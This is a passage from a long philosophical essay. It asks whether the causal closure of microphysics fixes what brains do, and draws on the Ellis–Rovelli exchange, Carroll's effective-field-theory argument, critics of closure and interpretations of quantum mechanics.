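# Causal closure of microphysics and whether it fixes what brains do

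## The claim that physics settles what a brain does

Many physicists hold that the laws and states of elementary matter settle everything a brain does, even though nobody could ever carry out the calculation. The cosmologist George Ellis disagrees, and argued in two papers that higher levels of organisation, from cells up to societies, have causal powers of their own. Carlo Rovelli, a theoretical physicist who works on quantum gravity, questioned those papers. Ellis published an edited version of their email exchange in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) and devoted the rest of that paper to answering it.

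Rovelli agrees with nearly everything Ellis says about how science works in practice. Nobody can account for living things in terms of particles, and people need high-level concepts to understand the world, a point Rovelli thinks many underrate. But Rovelli rejects the conclusion about particles that Ellis draws from this. For any phenomenon in a specific situation, Rovelli replies, the starting microphysical data "determines uniquely the probability distribution of the later outcomes". This holds even when the causes are high-level, because each of them is also an arrangement of particles. Somebody's excitement does change how electrons move in the body, but the excitement is itself a microphysical state of affairs. Once a physicist has "folded" it into the microphysics, nothing outside the microphysics remains to affect the outcome.

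Ellis asked Rovelli whether he meant only the particles of the person's own body or some larger set. Rovelli answered that he meant a larger set, since many outside influences act on a person. Ellis also asked whether this folding-in happens once or all the time. Rovelli said that it is not a process but a recognition of what the high-level things are in microphysical terms. If we do this at the start of a time interval, with enough detail to cover anything that matters, he argued, the microscopic evolution "does the job, whether or not we can compute". He supported this with a story about chess on two planets and a comparison with Jupiter's pull on the sea, and said that the burden of proof now lies with Ellis.

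Ellis edited all of these words and also drew up the list of agreements and disagreements that follows them. The central point can be checked independently, because Rovelli (2013) had already written in *Free Will, Determinism, Quantum Theory and Statistical Fluctuations*, an essay for the website Edge, that the equations of quantum mechanics do not determine what will happen but strictly determine its probability.

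The idea is much older than quantum mechanics. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and could analyze it all. For such a mind, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace added that human beings would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence, but that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and only our ignorance makes the two look different.

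### The terms

One small case will serve for all the definitions. At seven in the morning a person is eating breakfast. At eight, having heard a forecast of rain, the same person stands at the front door and decides to take an umbrella. (Ellis uses umbrellas too, as an example of how the weather gets into people's decisions.)

*Microphysics* means the laws and states of the smallest constituents relevant to ordinary matter, such as electrons and nuclei, or the quantum fields underlying them. A *microstate* is a complete microphysical description of a system at one time, and it contains no psychological descriptions such as "worried about getting wet". In classical physics it would give the position and momentum of every particle, while in quantum physics it is a quantum state.

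We should specify in advance what a microstate may include. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience (2011)* criticizes many philosophical discussions for never specifying which microscopic properties they are about. If a defender can keep adding properties until the microstate fixes the higher level, the claim that the lower level fixes the higher becomes trivially true. The wish for an umbrella therefore cannot be added to the microstate as an extra item, and can be there only as an arrangement of particles.

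A *brain outcome* is anything a brain does that one might want settled or explained, such as the decision at the door, a spoken word, or a spike (the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell uses to signal).

*Causal closure* is the thesis that only physical events and laws bring about physical events or set their chances. If someone's fingers close around an umbrella's handle, the thesis implies that any causes of that movement are physical. It allows that the decision to grasp the handle played a part, because the decision may itself be a physical event. It also leaves open whether the movement had to happen. Keil (2008) points out in *Determinism*, an encyclopedia article for neuroscientists, that a person can accept closure without believing that the future is fixed.

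Rovelli and Ellis use "causal closure" differently from the sense above and from each other. For Rovelli, a theory is causally closed when the initial conditions determine what follows, so his definition already includes determinism or a probabilistic version of it. Ellis replies that this is merely what mathematicians call a well-posed theory, one that gives a single outcome, or a single set of statistics, for the right data, boundary conditions and constraints. Such a theory does not specify where the data and constraints come from. He reserves "causal closure" for the presence of all the conditions that together suffice for a real event, and he thinks those conditions always span several levels. Some, but far from all, of the disagreement in the emails is therefore about vocabulary.

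*Determinism* is the thesis that the complete state at one time and the laws allow exactly one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it in nearly the same way. *Probabilistic determination* is the weaker thesis that the state and the laws fix a unique probability for each possible outcome but leave open which one occurs. If determinism holds, the breakfast-time state allows only one sort of morning. Under the weaker thesis alone, that state might give the umbrella a 70 per cent chance, which could differ only if the state or the laws differed. Rovelli's statement to Ellis requires only the weaker thesis.

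*Supervenience* is the relation in which no difference at a higher level is possible without some difference at the lower level, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) puts it, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Rovelli's Edge essay explains it with balloons. Balloons of equal radius and pressure can have their molecules in different places, but balloons of different radius cannot have their molecules in the same configuration. Likewise, a great many microstates would count as deciding to take the umbrella, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*, but there must be some difference in the particles between somebody who decides to take it and somebody who decides to leave it. Supervenience relates two levels at the same time and does not connect the state at seven o'clock with the state at eight.

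Nearly every statement of the view includes the phrase *in principle*, which means setting aside limits of knowledge, time and computing power. How much one may set aside is disputed.

### Fixing, predicting and explaining

Three questions about the umbrella are easy to run together.

Does the microstate at seven o'clock, together with the laws of physics, fix what happens at eight, or at least its probability? This is a question about the world, and it has an answer even if nobody will ever know it.

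Whether anyone could have predicted the decision depends on the predictor's information and means of calculation. The person's spouse may predict it very well from the forecast alone, knowing nothing about electrons. An outcome can also be fixed even if no one can predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism concludes that, for human beings and other finite agents, predictability and determinism "are simply not logically connected at all". Keil traces the habit of confusing them to Laplace, whose imagined calculating intelligence combines the idea that the future is fixed with the idea that a mind could foresee it.

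People accept "It was going to rain, and I had a meeting to get to" as an explanation of a decision. A list of the states of some 10²⁶ atoms does not seem to be an explanation of that kind. Even if physics settles what a brain does, that does not establish whether the list contains everything the ordinary explanation contains.

Neither Ellis nor Rovelli consistently separates the question of whether microphysics determines what a brain does from the question of whether it could be predicted. In Ellis's summary, Rovelli's thesis is that "in principle, we could entirely deduce what happens" without high-level concepts, which is a claim about what an idealised reasoner could predict. Ellis's own argument relies on inferring indeterminacy from unpredictability. He writes that the later data of a brain cannot be predicted from the earlier data even in principle, and that the earlier data therefore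 leave the microphysical evolution undetermined.

### The argument from closure

Rovelli never sets out his reasoning as a formal proof. In numbered steps it comes to this:

1. Causal closure holds for the matter of the brain.
2. The laws take a complete microstate to exactly one future, or to exactly one set of probabilities for possible futures.
3. The starting microstate includes everything that can reach the brain before the outcome occurs.
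4. No brain outcome can differ without a microphysical difference.

*Therefore the starting microstate and the laws fix the brain outcome, or fix its probability.*

5. That nobody can carry out the calculation changes nothing in steps 1 to 4, nor in what follows from them.

If the first four steps are true, the conclusion follows, and some notation shows why. Let *s* be the complete microstate at seven o'clock, and let *T* be the rule by which the laws take a state at seven to a state at eight. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels (2014)* treats dynamics in this way, as a map from states to states. Because *T* is a function, each state has exactly one successor, which is determinism from past to future. Let *σ* be the rule that assigns each microstate its higher-level state, such as "has decided to take the umbrella". Many microstates can share one value of *σ*, but each microstate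 has only one. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics (2015)* interprets a function of this kind as the supervenience relation itself.

The outcome at eight is then *σ*(*T*(*s*)). Step 2 supplies exactly one *T*(*s*), and step 4 assigns exactly one outcome to it. Steps 1 and 3 ensure that *T* needs no input except *s*, since step 1 excludes non-physical influences and step 3 excludes physical influences from places the description omits.

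The same reasoning applies when the laws give only probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state at seven can lead to three microstates at eight, with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In the first two the person has decided to take the umbrella, and in the third they have not, so the chance of an umbrella decision is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 0.8 has to reject at least one of the four steps. They might argue that the wish to stay dry is something over and above the particles and shifts the odds (against step 1), that the laws do not yield definite chances at all (against step 2), that the description omitted a neighbour who is about to shout that it is pouring (against step 3), or that the third microstate could sometimes also be a decision to take the umbrella (against step 4).

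The argument gets from seven o'clock to the decision entirely through the states of the particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who gets up during a football match to fetch a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 entails that Ted fetches the beer, but only by entailing the entire physical state of affairs at the later time. No law in the argument leads directly from a microstate to an event involving a beer or an umbrella.

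For the same reason, the conclusion has limited implications for minds, because it concerns what the *microstate* fixes, and a person's state of mind is far coarser. Two people with the same memories, the same mood and the same forecast can differ in their particles, so they can decide differently even if every particle moves deterministically. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* states more generally that a deterministic system can become indeterministic at a higher level when many microstates are grouped into one higher-level state, a step known as coarse-graining. Rovelli himself, in the Edge essay, calls physical determinism perfectly consistent with "psychic indeterminism".

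### The further step to explanation

Many people further conclude that because microphysics fixes an outcome, it also suffices to explain it. This stronger claim, *explanatory sufficiency*, is that a microphysical account leaves nothing about an outcome unexplained. None of the numbered steps contains this claim, and the notation above has no symbol for explaining. Appealing to supervenience doesn't supply an explanation either, because the relation is not itself explanatory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on it. The stronger claim needs another premise, roughly that whatever fixes an outcome also explains it.

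In *The laws of physics are just one window on reality*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, Rovelli says he often hears that whoever knows the fundamental equations knows everything about the world, and he calls this nonsense. He writes that it is true but useless to say a car broke down because the laws of physics dictated it, and that the person to ask is the mechanic. So someone can defend every step of the argument from closure and still think that physics explains rather little of what people do.

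### Where Ellis objects

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny at least one of the first four steps. Anyone who rejects explanatory sufficiency can instead accept the conclusion but reject the further inference. Ellis objects at nearly all of these points.

Against step 1, he holds that no single level is causally complete, and that only particles, cells, persons and societies together supply the conditions for what happens. Against step 2, he says that probabilities are not enough, because quantum physics does not determine which individual events occur, including the particular words in Rovelli's emails. Against step 3, he argues that a brain is an open system whose starting state cannot contain the information that will reach it later. He argues that including the whole universe in the starting state fails too, partly because of quantum events, chaotic weather and the many microstates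 that can realise one thought.

He largely grants step 4, agreeing that the microstate at one moment fixes the higher levels at that same moment, though not at a later one. Against step 5, he argues that some of what acts on brains, such as storms and mutating viruses, is unpredictable in principle, and he takes this as evidence that outcomes are not fixed, as well as that they cannot be forecast. He also rejects explanatory sufficiency, arguing that physicists study only what Aristotle called efficient causes, the forces that bring a change about, while an account of a human action must also mention matter, form and purpose.

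## Causal closure and the evidence for it in brain matter

Step 1 of the argument from closure is that causal closure holds for the matter of the brain. Philosophers have defended several theses under that name. Some are too weak to support the argument and others rule out more than it requires, so we should specify which thesis it needs before weighing the evidence.

### The versions of closure

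The simplest version of causal closure is that every physical event has a physical cause. Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, finds this too strong, because the big bang was presumably a physical event and may have had no cause, and too weak, because a physical cause might still need a soul's help to produce its effect. Montero's revised version is that every physical phenomenon that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient *physical* cause, where a sufficient cause is one that guarantees its effect without help.

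This version still allows non-physical causes, as long as they are superfluous. If nerve signals are enough to close someone's fingers around an umbrella, a soul could also be willing the same movement at the same moment. On a stronger version, physical effects have *only* physical causes, so the soul could not be a cause of the movement. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used formulations of quite different strength. *Grounding Causal Closure* adopts one in which a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. Montero quotes another in which no causal chain crosses between the physical and the non-physical in either direction, so a punch in the stomach could not cause a non-physical pain.

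David Papineau, one of the most thorough defenders of closure, wrote in 1990 that earlier physical events and physical laws determine every physical event or its chances (quoted in Gabbani 2013).

Step 1 requires Papineau's version. On the usual view of quantum physics, nothing guarantees that a radioactive atom in somebody's brain will decay in the next minute, so Montero's repaired version does not apply to it, and a soul could double the odds of decay without violating the principle. The "only physical causes" version excludes such a soul, but it also excludes a soul that always pushes exactly as the neurons were already pushing, which would make no difference to what the microstate fixes. The argument requires that nothing except physical states and laws makes a difference to the chances. This wording also suits Rovelli, who told Ellis that he instinctively sides with Bertrand Russell's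 view that physics contains regularities and laws, but no "causes".

Each of these can take a "domain" or a "level" form, a distinction that Buhler (2020), in *No Good Arguments for Causal Closure*, takes from Robert Garcia. A domain version requires only that the causes of physical events be physical, at whatever scale, so a baseball bat could have powers that its atoms lack. A level version requires microscopic effects to have microscopic causes. The argument from closure needs a level version because the only input to the rule *T*, which takes the state at seven o'clock to the state at eight, is a microstate. Someone who thinks, as Ellis does, that cells have causal powers of their own can agree that nothing nonphysical acts on neurons and still reject step 1.

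The same atom illustrates Keil's point that closure leaves the future open. In a universe containing only that atom, physical law gives it some chance of decaying each minute, and nothing non-physical alters that chance. Closure is true, yet the atom may or may not decay in the next minute. Determinism does not imply closure either. If souls moved bodies according to strict laws, the future would be fixed but closure would be false. Many nineteenth-century scientists held a similar view.

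### Conservation of energy and the search for special forces

Papineau traces the history of causal closure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). The "mechanical philosophers" of the early seventeenth century held that a body changes its motion only when another body hits it. Leibniz saw that this ruled out Descartes's view that an immaterial mind can move a body. Newton's physics made that possible again, because it related forces to motions without limiting what kinds of force exist. Early Newtonians listed mental and vital forces alongside magnetism and gravity, and the laws of motion allowed mental forces to arise spontaneously.

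In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists came to accept that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. Hermann von Helmholtz, who did much to establish the principle, used it to argue against the existence of a life force. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* reproduces an account of his reasoning by the vitalist Hans Driesch. If a life force could briefly suspend a body's weight, one could lift the body without doing work, let its weight return, and extract work from its fall as often as one liked. Daniel Dennett has argued similarly against immaterial minds, on the grounds that changing a particle's path takes energy and a mind with no mass has no energy to supply.

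Energy conservation alone cannot establish closure, however, and Papineau does not think it can. Suppose that a mental force acts on the ions in a nerve cell, and that its strength depends on an ion's position in the way that a spring's pull depends on its length. Such a force has a potential energy of its own, and the total

*K* + *U*(physical) + *U*(mental)

can stay constant, where *K* is kinetic energy and each *U* a potential energy. When the ion speeds up, the mental term falls by the same amount. Energy conservation holds and closure fails. The phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of the time when people took this idea seriously. What conservation does exclude, according to Papineau, is a mental force that comes and goes spontaneously, since nothing would then prevent a net gain of energy. Mental forces would have to follow strict laws, but they could still exist.

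The argument has other gaps. A force at right angles to a particle's motion changes its direction without changing its energy, so a mind that only steered particles this way would not change their energy. It would still have to conserve momentum, which is why serious versions of the argument use more than one conservation law. Buhler also raises a dilemma about scope. Conservation laws that describe only the physical systems people have observed are compatible with non-physical influences elsewhere, but reading the laws as ruling out such influences everywhere already assumes closure.

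*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes a stranger case, in which a cue ball strikes an eight ball. A non-physical stuff, "ectoplasm", is about to stop the eight ball, but a second non-physical stuff always blocks the first, and the eight ball rolls into the pocket exactly as physics predicts. Without the blocker it would have stopped short, so the blocker is a cause of its arrival, though it transferred no energy to anything. The physical facts and laws are the same as ours, yet a physical event has a non-physical cause. This seems to show that physics does not logically entail closure as a thesis about causes. The case does not undermine the argument from closure, because every ball and particle in that world still goes where the physical laws send it, and someone who applied those laws to the microstate would correctly predict what happens.

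For Papineau, the decisive evidence came from physiology. During the twentieth century, physiologists studied living tissue in detail, especially nerve cells, and found no physical effects that required forces absent outside living bodies. By the middle of the century, only a minority still believed in special mental or vital forces. Here "physical" means not fundamentally mental or vital, as Papineau defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*. Defining it as "whatever physicists end up studying" would make closure too easy to defend because, as Montero observes, a future physics might include fundamental mental properties.

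Montero doubts that the failure to find mental forces is good evidence that there are none. She has never seen a cat in the alley behind her home at night, but she has walked there only by day. A physiologist who studies only the bodily causes of bodily movements may be in the same position. This seems right about a mental cause that makes no difference to any movement, but such a cause does not threaten step 1. A mental force that did make a difference would have to move something, such as an ion or a membrane, and physiologists do look at those. They would see, for example, a current too large for the voltage that drives it.

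Buhler objects that defenders of closure generalise from a biased sample, the mysteries that researchers have already solved. Buhler argues that researchers looked only for physical causes, and that the remaining mysteries, such as consciousness, may be unsolved because they are different. The sample isn't random, but it includes the parts of the nervous system where one would most expect a mental force to operate, and this matters more than the number of cases. The physiological evidence is strong against large special forces but, because it is imprecise, much weaker against tiny ones. Explaining a nerve impulse by the flow of sodium and potassium ions does not involve accounting for the path of every ion.

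### Carroll's argument from effective field theory

The physicist Sean Carroll relies on far more precise measurements, though they come from particle colliders instead of living tissue. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life completely, at one level of description. The level is that of the Core Theory, the Standard Model of particle physics joined with general relativity for weak gravity. Frank Wilczek preferred this name to "Standard Model" partly because, as Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, put it, leaving gravity out of the inventory of established physics is "perverse". The argument has five premises:

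1. The laws underlying everyday life, whatever they are, take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it fits all known data from everyday conditions.
3. Within this framework there are two ways to modify it: change the behaviour of the known fields, or add new fields.
4. Changes to the known fields that were big enough to matter would grossly violate what the framework leads one to expect, and experiments also constrain them.
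5. Experiments show that any new fields are too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.

A quantum field theory treats particles as excitations of fields that fill space. It is *effective* if it is meant to hold only below some energy, the cutoff, written Λ. Physicists can calculate what happens at low energies without knowing what happens at very high energies and very short distances, because they can absorb the unknown physics into the coefficients of the low-energy equations. In support of premise 1, Carroll cites Steven Weinberg's argument that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it satisfies quantum mechanics, relativity and a form of locality, and contains particles. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. If it is true, everyday life would look the same even if the deepest theory involved strings or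 discrete space.

The cutoff also gives an effective field theory a built-in range of validity, which Newton's law of gravity lacks. Before anyone tested Newton's law, it might have failed for strong gravity (as it does), very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and nothing in the equation indicated which. To tell whether an effective field theory applies, one checks how much energy particles exchange when they interact. For the Core Theory, one must also check that gravity is weak, which in practice means staying away from black holes.

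Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per interaction. Carroll's *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, a companion paper from the same year, compares this with the chemistry of living things, which involves less than 10² electronvolts. A bond between two carbon atoms, for example, has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts. Brains would fall outside the tested range only if physicists were wrong about the range by a factor of more than a billion. The number of particles in a brain, some 10²⁷, makes no difference because the criterion is the energy of each interaction, not the total.

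Premise 4 depends on how unknown high-energy physics would show up in the low-energy equations. For a simple field φ, the potential energy is a series:

*V* = ½*m*²φ² + *c*₃Λφ³ + *c*₄φ⁴ + (*c*₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (*c*₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

The terms after φ⁴ have the cutoff Λ in the denominator, so they shrink as the energy falls below Λ. At 100 electronvolts, with Λ at 10¹¹ electronvolts, the φ⁶ term is about (10²/10¹¹)², or 10⁻¹⁸, times the size of the φ⁴ term, provided the coefficients are of roughly ordinary size. Carroll calls that condition a "natural" expectation that holds where physicists can calculate the coefficients. Only a few terms matter at low energy, and the Core Theory already contains all of those that its symmetries permit.

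The remaining possibility is that an unknown field affects brains. If its particle, X, takes part in the chemistry of thought, it must interact with ordinary matter, such as electrons. In quantum field theory, crossing symmetry relates the strength of an interaction to that of the process obtained by turning its diagram on its side. If an electron can scatter off an X, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X, at a related rate. Colliders can therefore make any particle that affects brains.

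Such a particle would leave no track, but it would give other particles an extra way to decay. The Z boson, a heavy particle that physicists produced in large numbers at the Large Electron-Positron Collider, decays faster the more kinds of light particle it can decay into. From its measured decay, physicists inferred 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino-like particle. The three known neutrinos account for that, so there is no further particle lighter than about 4×10¹⁰ electronvolts that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos hardly interact with ordinary matter. Of the 10²¹ or so that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. Much heavier particles could have gone undetected at colliders, but they would have to be scarce. For their total mass not to exceed that of dark matter, there could be no more than about three particles of 10¹¹ electronvolts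 per litre.

A new field might instead produce a weak long-range force between neurons, or even between brains. Experiments show that any such force is weaker than gravity at ranges above a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, which is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

Carroll acknowledges that this argument for step 1 assumes an entirely physical world, so it cannot serve as independent evidence against souls. Crossing symmetry limits things that obey quantum field theory, and a soul need not obey it. In the companion paper, he considers such a case. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of an outcome *a* by the Born rule, *p*(*a*) = |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is a number that the quantum state assigns to the outcome. This rule could be replaced with *p*(*a*) = *f*(ψₐ, *M*ₐ), where *M*ₐ is some mental aspect of the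 situation. Chemical reactions in a brain might then run at slightly different rates, even though every experiment on unconscious equipment gave the usual results.

Carroll replies that this would be a "wild modification" of physics, and that a serious proposal would have to specify what *M* is, how it changes and what the function *f* looks like. That demand is reasonable, but it makes the idea unattractive without refuting it. The argument is much stronger against unknown *physical* influences, and Papineau's evidence against those was thin. If the world is physical, an account of the brain in terms of the known particles and forces leaves out no important ingredient.

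### Rovelli on the burden of proof

Rovelli gives a much shorter defence of closure in the exchange with Ellis. He argues that no phenomenon has ever proved microphysics wrong within its domain of validity, so by induction and Occam's razor it is a good assumption that microphysics holds throughout that domain. Some phenomena are too complex to calculate, but this shows only that our tools are limited. Anyone who thinks that microphysics fails to settle what happens in brains therefore has to produce the evidence. Rovelli adds that if it did fail, we would have found cases where its laws break down.

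Our inability to calculate a brain's behavior from microphysics is evidence neither for nor against microphysics, so all the support has to come from simpler systems. Generalizing from hydrogen atoms to brains requires a reason to think the two are alike in the relevant respect. Carroll's argument provides one, since the electrons in both exchange energies of the same modest size.

Ellis agrees that everything rests on immutable lower-level laws, "unaffected by context", so he accepts the first of Rovelli's points. He objects that these laws alone do not amount to closure, because the structures around the particles determine how the general laws apply in a particular case. Rovelli's burden-of-proof argument is effective against anyone who expects electrons in a brain to disobey the laws of physics, but it is less effective against Ellis.

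### Objections to the evidence

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright thinks that physicists' successes don't justify extending their laws everywhere. In *Reply*, a response to critics of her book *The Dappled World*, she writes that a theory "stretches only so far as its interpretive models fit". On this view, physicists may assign an object a gravitational force only where there are masses at a distance, and an electric force only where there are charges. She accepts that forces add up reliably, but treats it as a separate question whether everything that can move an object is a force. In the experiments that best confirm the laws, people have also shielded the apparatus from disturbances, and they usually have to describe the shielding in terms that belong to engineering or to no known physics.

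Carroll raises a version of this worry himself when he asks whether results from colliders apply to something as complicated as a brain. He answers that the limits of an effective field theory depend on energy and gravity, not on how tidy the system is. A defender can add that a shield is still only atoms when described in an engineer's vocabulary. Neither reply would satisfy someone who doubts that the framework applies outside the situations physicists have modelled with it, and Cartwright is right that nobody has modelled a brain that way. But she does not claim to have shown that the laws fail there, and she says the evidence is not compelling for either side.

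In *The Hidden Premise in the Causal Argument for Physicalism*, Bishop makes a logical point by comparing closure to Newton's first law. The law describes how a body moves if no outside force acts on it, but does not imply that there are no outside forces. Bishop argues that closure likewise describes how physical events and laws bring about later physical events in the absence of non-physical influences. Gravity is enough to make an apple fall unless somebody catches it, and an electric field can hold up a charged apple without violating any law. Bishop suggests that an intention to vote might similarly take over the normal workings of the nervous system and raise an arm. Excluding this requires the further premise that only physical causes are effective, which is what the physicalist wanted to prove.

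This is a good objection to anyone who treats closure as a result of physics. But the argument from closure openly takes closure as a premise, so the question is whether there is evidence for the unqualified version. Bishop thinks there can't be, because the experiments all assume that no non-physical influences are present. But experimenters can discover that such an assumption is false. Someone who knew only about gravity and saw a charged apple hanging in the air would realise the theory was missing something. If intentions acted on nerve cells from outside physics, they should leave similar anomalies, and the physiologists in Papineau's history found none.

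Barbara Drossel, a condensed-matter physicist who has also written with Ellis, argues in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) that physicists always add something from outside the microscopic theory when they derive the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. To calculate how a crystal vibrates, they assume that the atomic nuclei have definite positions, as in classical physics, though quantum mechanics alone would allow them to be spread over many positions at once. To derive the laws of heat, they assume a random initial state, and so assume the randomness they hoped to explain. Drossel concludes that belief in closure reflects a metaphysical commitment more than empirical evidence.

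Some of this borrowing is harmless. Saying that the nuclei sit in a lattice gives information about the microstate, in the way that Rovelli "folds" high-level facts into the microphysics. The argument from closure starts from the actual initial state, so it does not need to assume a random one, as physicists do when they don't know the actual state. The remaining puzzle, why large objects have definite positions at all, is part of the dispute over quantum measurement. Carroll points out that several purely physical solutions have been proposed, but Drossel doubts that any purely microscopic theory could solve it. This part of the objection stands until physicists agree on a solution.

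It is harder to dismiss her argument that all known laws are approximations, and that in a large system even minute errors can grow until the theory gives the wrong result. Carroll's corrections of one part in 10¹⁸ are negligible for the strength of a chemical bond, but after years of amplified disturbances they might affect whether a particular person takes an umbrella on a particular day. The Core Theory could therefore be accurate enough for every practical purpose without fixing every individual outcome or its exact probability. A defender of closure can answer that the corrections would come from deeper physics, so microphysics still fixes the outcomes or their probabilities even if the Core Theory does not. But this answer relies on laws that nobody has yet written down, and the collider evidence supports it only indirectly.

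Page (2020), a physicist who expects closure to survive, writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. Very few experiments in fundamental physics take place inside them. Page describes an effect that such experiments could have missed. Suppose that each conscious experience corresponds to a mathematical operator spread over many atoms, and that these operators also contribute to the equation by which the quantum state evolves. Signals might then cross part of a brain faster than light. They would arrive between 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) and 300 picoseconds earlier than light would, depending on the size of the region, and the difference would be extremely hard to detect.

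Page considers the effect improbable, since it would complicate the theory for no known reason. The usual reply is that brains are made of the same particles as everything else, and that most of what we know about places where nobody has done the experiment comes from indirect evidence. This reply is strong, but it doesn't contradict Page's description of the evidence. His example also shows that the Core Theory could fail in brains while closure still held, because the new operators would be part of the laws, and the quantum state and the amended equation would together still fix what came next.

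In *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical*, Swinburne (2019), a philosopher who believes in the soul, argues that nobody could ever be justified in believing closure, even if it were true. He starts from the fact that scientific theories rest on observations, which scientists remember and report. We trust a memory because we think a past experience left a trace in the brain that now produces the memory. We trust testimony because we think the speaker's intention to tell us something caused the words. In both cases a mental event causes a physical one, which closure as Swinburne defines it forbids, so evidence for closure would undermine itself.

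Swinburne concedes that a past event might leave a trace in an observer's brain that later causes a true report, with no conscious experience playing a part, and that we could stretch the words "memory" and "testimony" to cover this. But a scientist must also know what the theory predicts. That usually means trusting someone's word, or one's own notes, that the calculations looked correct. Swinburne thinks such trust requires that a conscious insight caused the report.

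Swinburne's argument depends heavily on how he defines mental and physical events. He calls an event mental if its subject has privileged access to it, and physical if nobody does, so no event can be both. Rovelli would not accept this, since he treats states of mind as configurations of particles. On his view, when an intention to report a result moves the speaker's lips, one physical event causes another, which is consistent with closure. Swinburne's objection thus applies to people who accept closure and also think that minds are separate from matter. As for calculations, a pocket calculator gives trustworthy answers because its circuits follow the rules of arithmetic, and nobody supposes that it needs conscious insight to do so.

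## Determinism, chance and noise in neurons

Closure limits what kinds of thing can influence a neuron, but it leaves open how far the physical influences determine the result. Step 2 of the argument from closure adds that they fix either a single future or a single set of probabilities. Physicists have disagreed for a century about whether only one future is possible, and the claim that the probabilities are definite is much easier to defend.

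### What quantum mechanics leaves open

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for change. While nobody measures a system, its quantum state ψ follows the Schrödinger equation,

*iħ* dψ/d*t* = *H*ψ,

where *H* represents the system's energy and *ħ* is a constant of nature. No chance enters here, and each state now leads to exactly one state at any later time. When somebody measures the system, the Born rule takes over and turns the numbers in the state, called amplitudes, into probabilities by squaring their size. If an unstable atom's state assigns 0.6 to "has decayed" and 0.8 to "is intact", a physicist who checks has a 36 per cent chance of finding it decayed and a 64 per cent chance of finding it intact. The state then "collapses" to match the result, and the Schrödinger equation applies again from there. As Carroll explains, the textbook theory has no hidden structure beneath the amplitudes,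 so two atoms in exactly the same state can do different things.

Textbooks do not define a measurement, so it is unclear what counts as one in a brain, where no one is running an experiment. Several interpretations of quantum mechanics address this problem, but they differ on what a complete microstate fixes.

In *collapse* theories, collapse is a physical process that happens at random, with or without an observer. The best-known ones add a random term to the Schrödinger equation. A single particle hardly ever collapses, but the rate rises with the number of particles, so a large object in two places at once settles into one of them extremely fast. The state at seven o'clock then fixes only the probability of the umbrella decision.

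On the *many-worlds* interpretation there is no collapse. Every result with a nonzero amplitude occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, and the state at seven completely fixes the state at eight. But the state at eight may include one branch where the person takes the umbrella and another where the person leaves it. The rule *σ*, which assigns each microstate a single higher-level state, must then be applied to each branch separately, and the Born rule gives each branch a weight. Why these weights should be treated as probabilities is disputed.

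In *pilot-wave* theory, which David Bohm developed in the 1950s, particles always have exact positions, and the quantum state steers them. The quantum state and all the positions together make up the complete microstate, which allows only one future. Probabilities reflect our ignorance of the positions, though no experiment could remove this ignorance.

Bell's theorem has not refuted theories like Bohm's, although many people think it has. The theorem applies only to local hidden variables, a restriction that *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) omits when it says the theorem seems to rule out hidden variables. John Bell considered pairs of particles from a common source that physicists measure far apart, choosing a detector setting on each side. He proved that the correlations between the results are limited if each result depends only on the setting on its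 own side and on whatever the particles brought from the source, and if the settings are independent of what the particles brought. In the most common version, a certain combination of correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly measured values above 2.

This excludes *local* hidden variables, if the settings are independent. In Bohm's theory, the setting on one side instantly affects the particle on the other, so the theory predicts the same correlations and remains deterministic. *Physics without Determinism* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2019) also classifies it as deterministic. Many physicists dislike instantaneous influences because they fit badly with relativity, which is a reason to doubt the theory but doesn't refute it.

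Step 2 therefore holds in some form on each interpretation. Pilot-wave theory allows only one future, and collapse theories give one set of probabilities. Many-worlds gives one future for the universe as a whole and weights for what any person in it will find.

### Three grades of determinism

Ellis, with Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, both of Trinity College Dublin, wrote a paper that argues broadly against determinism in physics and in brains. They distinguish three views. *Universal determinism* holds that the whole universe is deterministic. *Classical determinism* allows for quantum chance but holds that it never makes a difference to anything as large as a neuron. *Determinism-plus-randomness* holds that brains mostly run deterministically, but that a quantum event occasionally "percolates up" and changes a decision.

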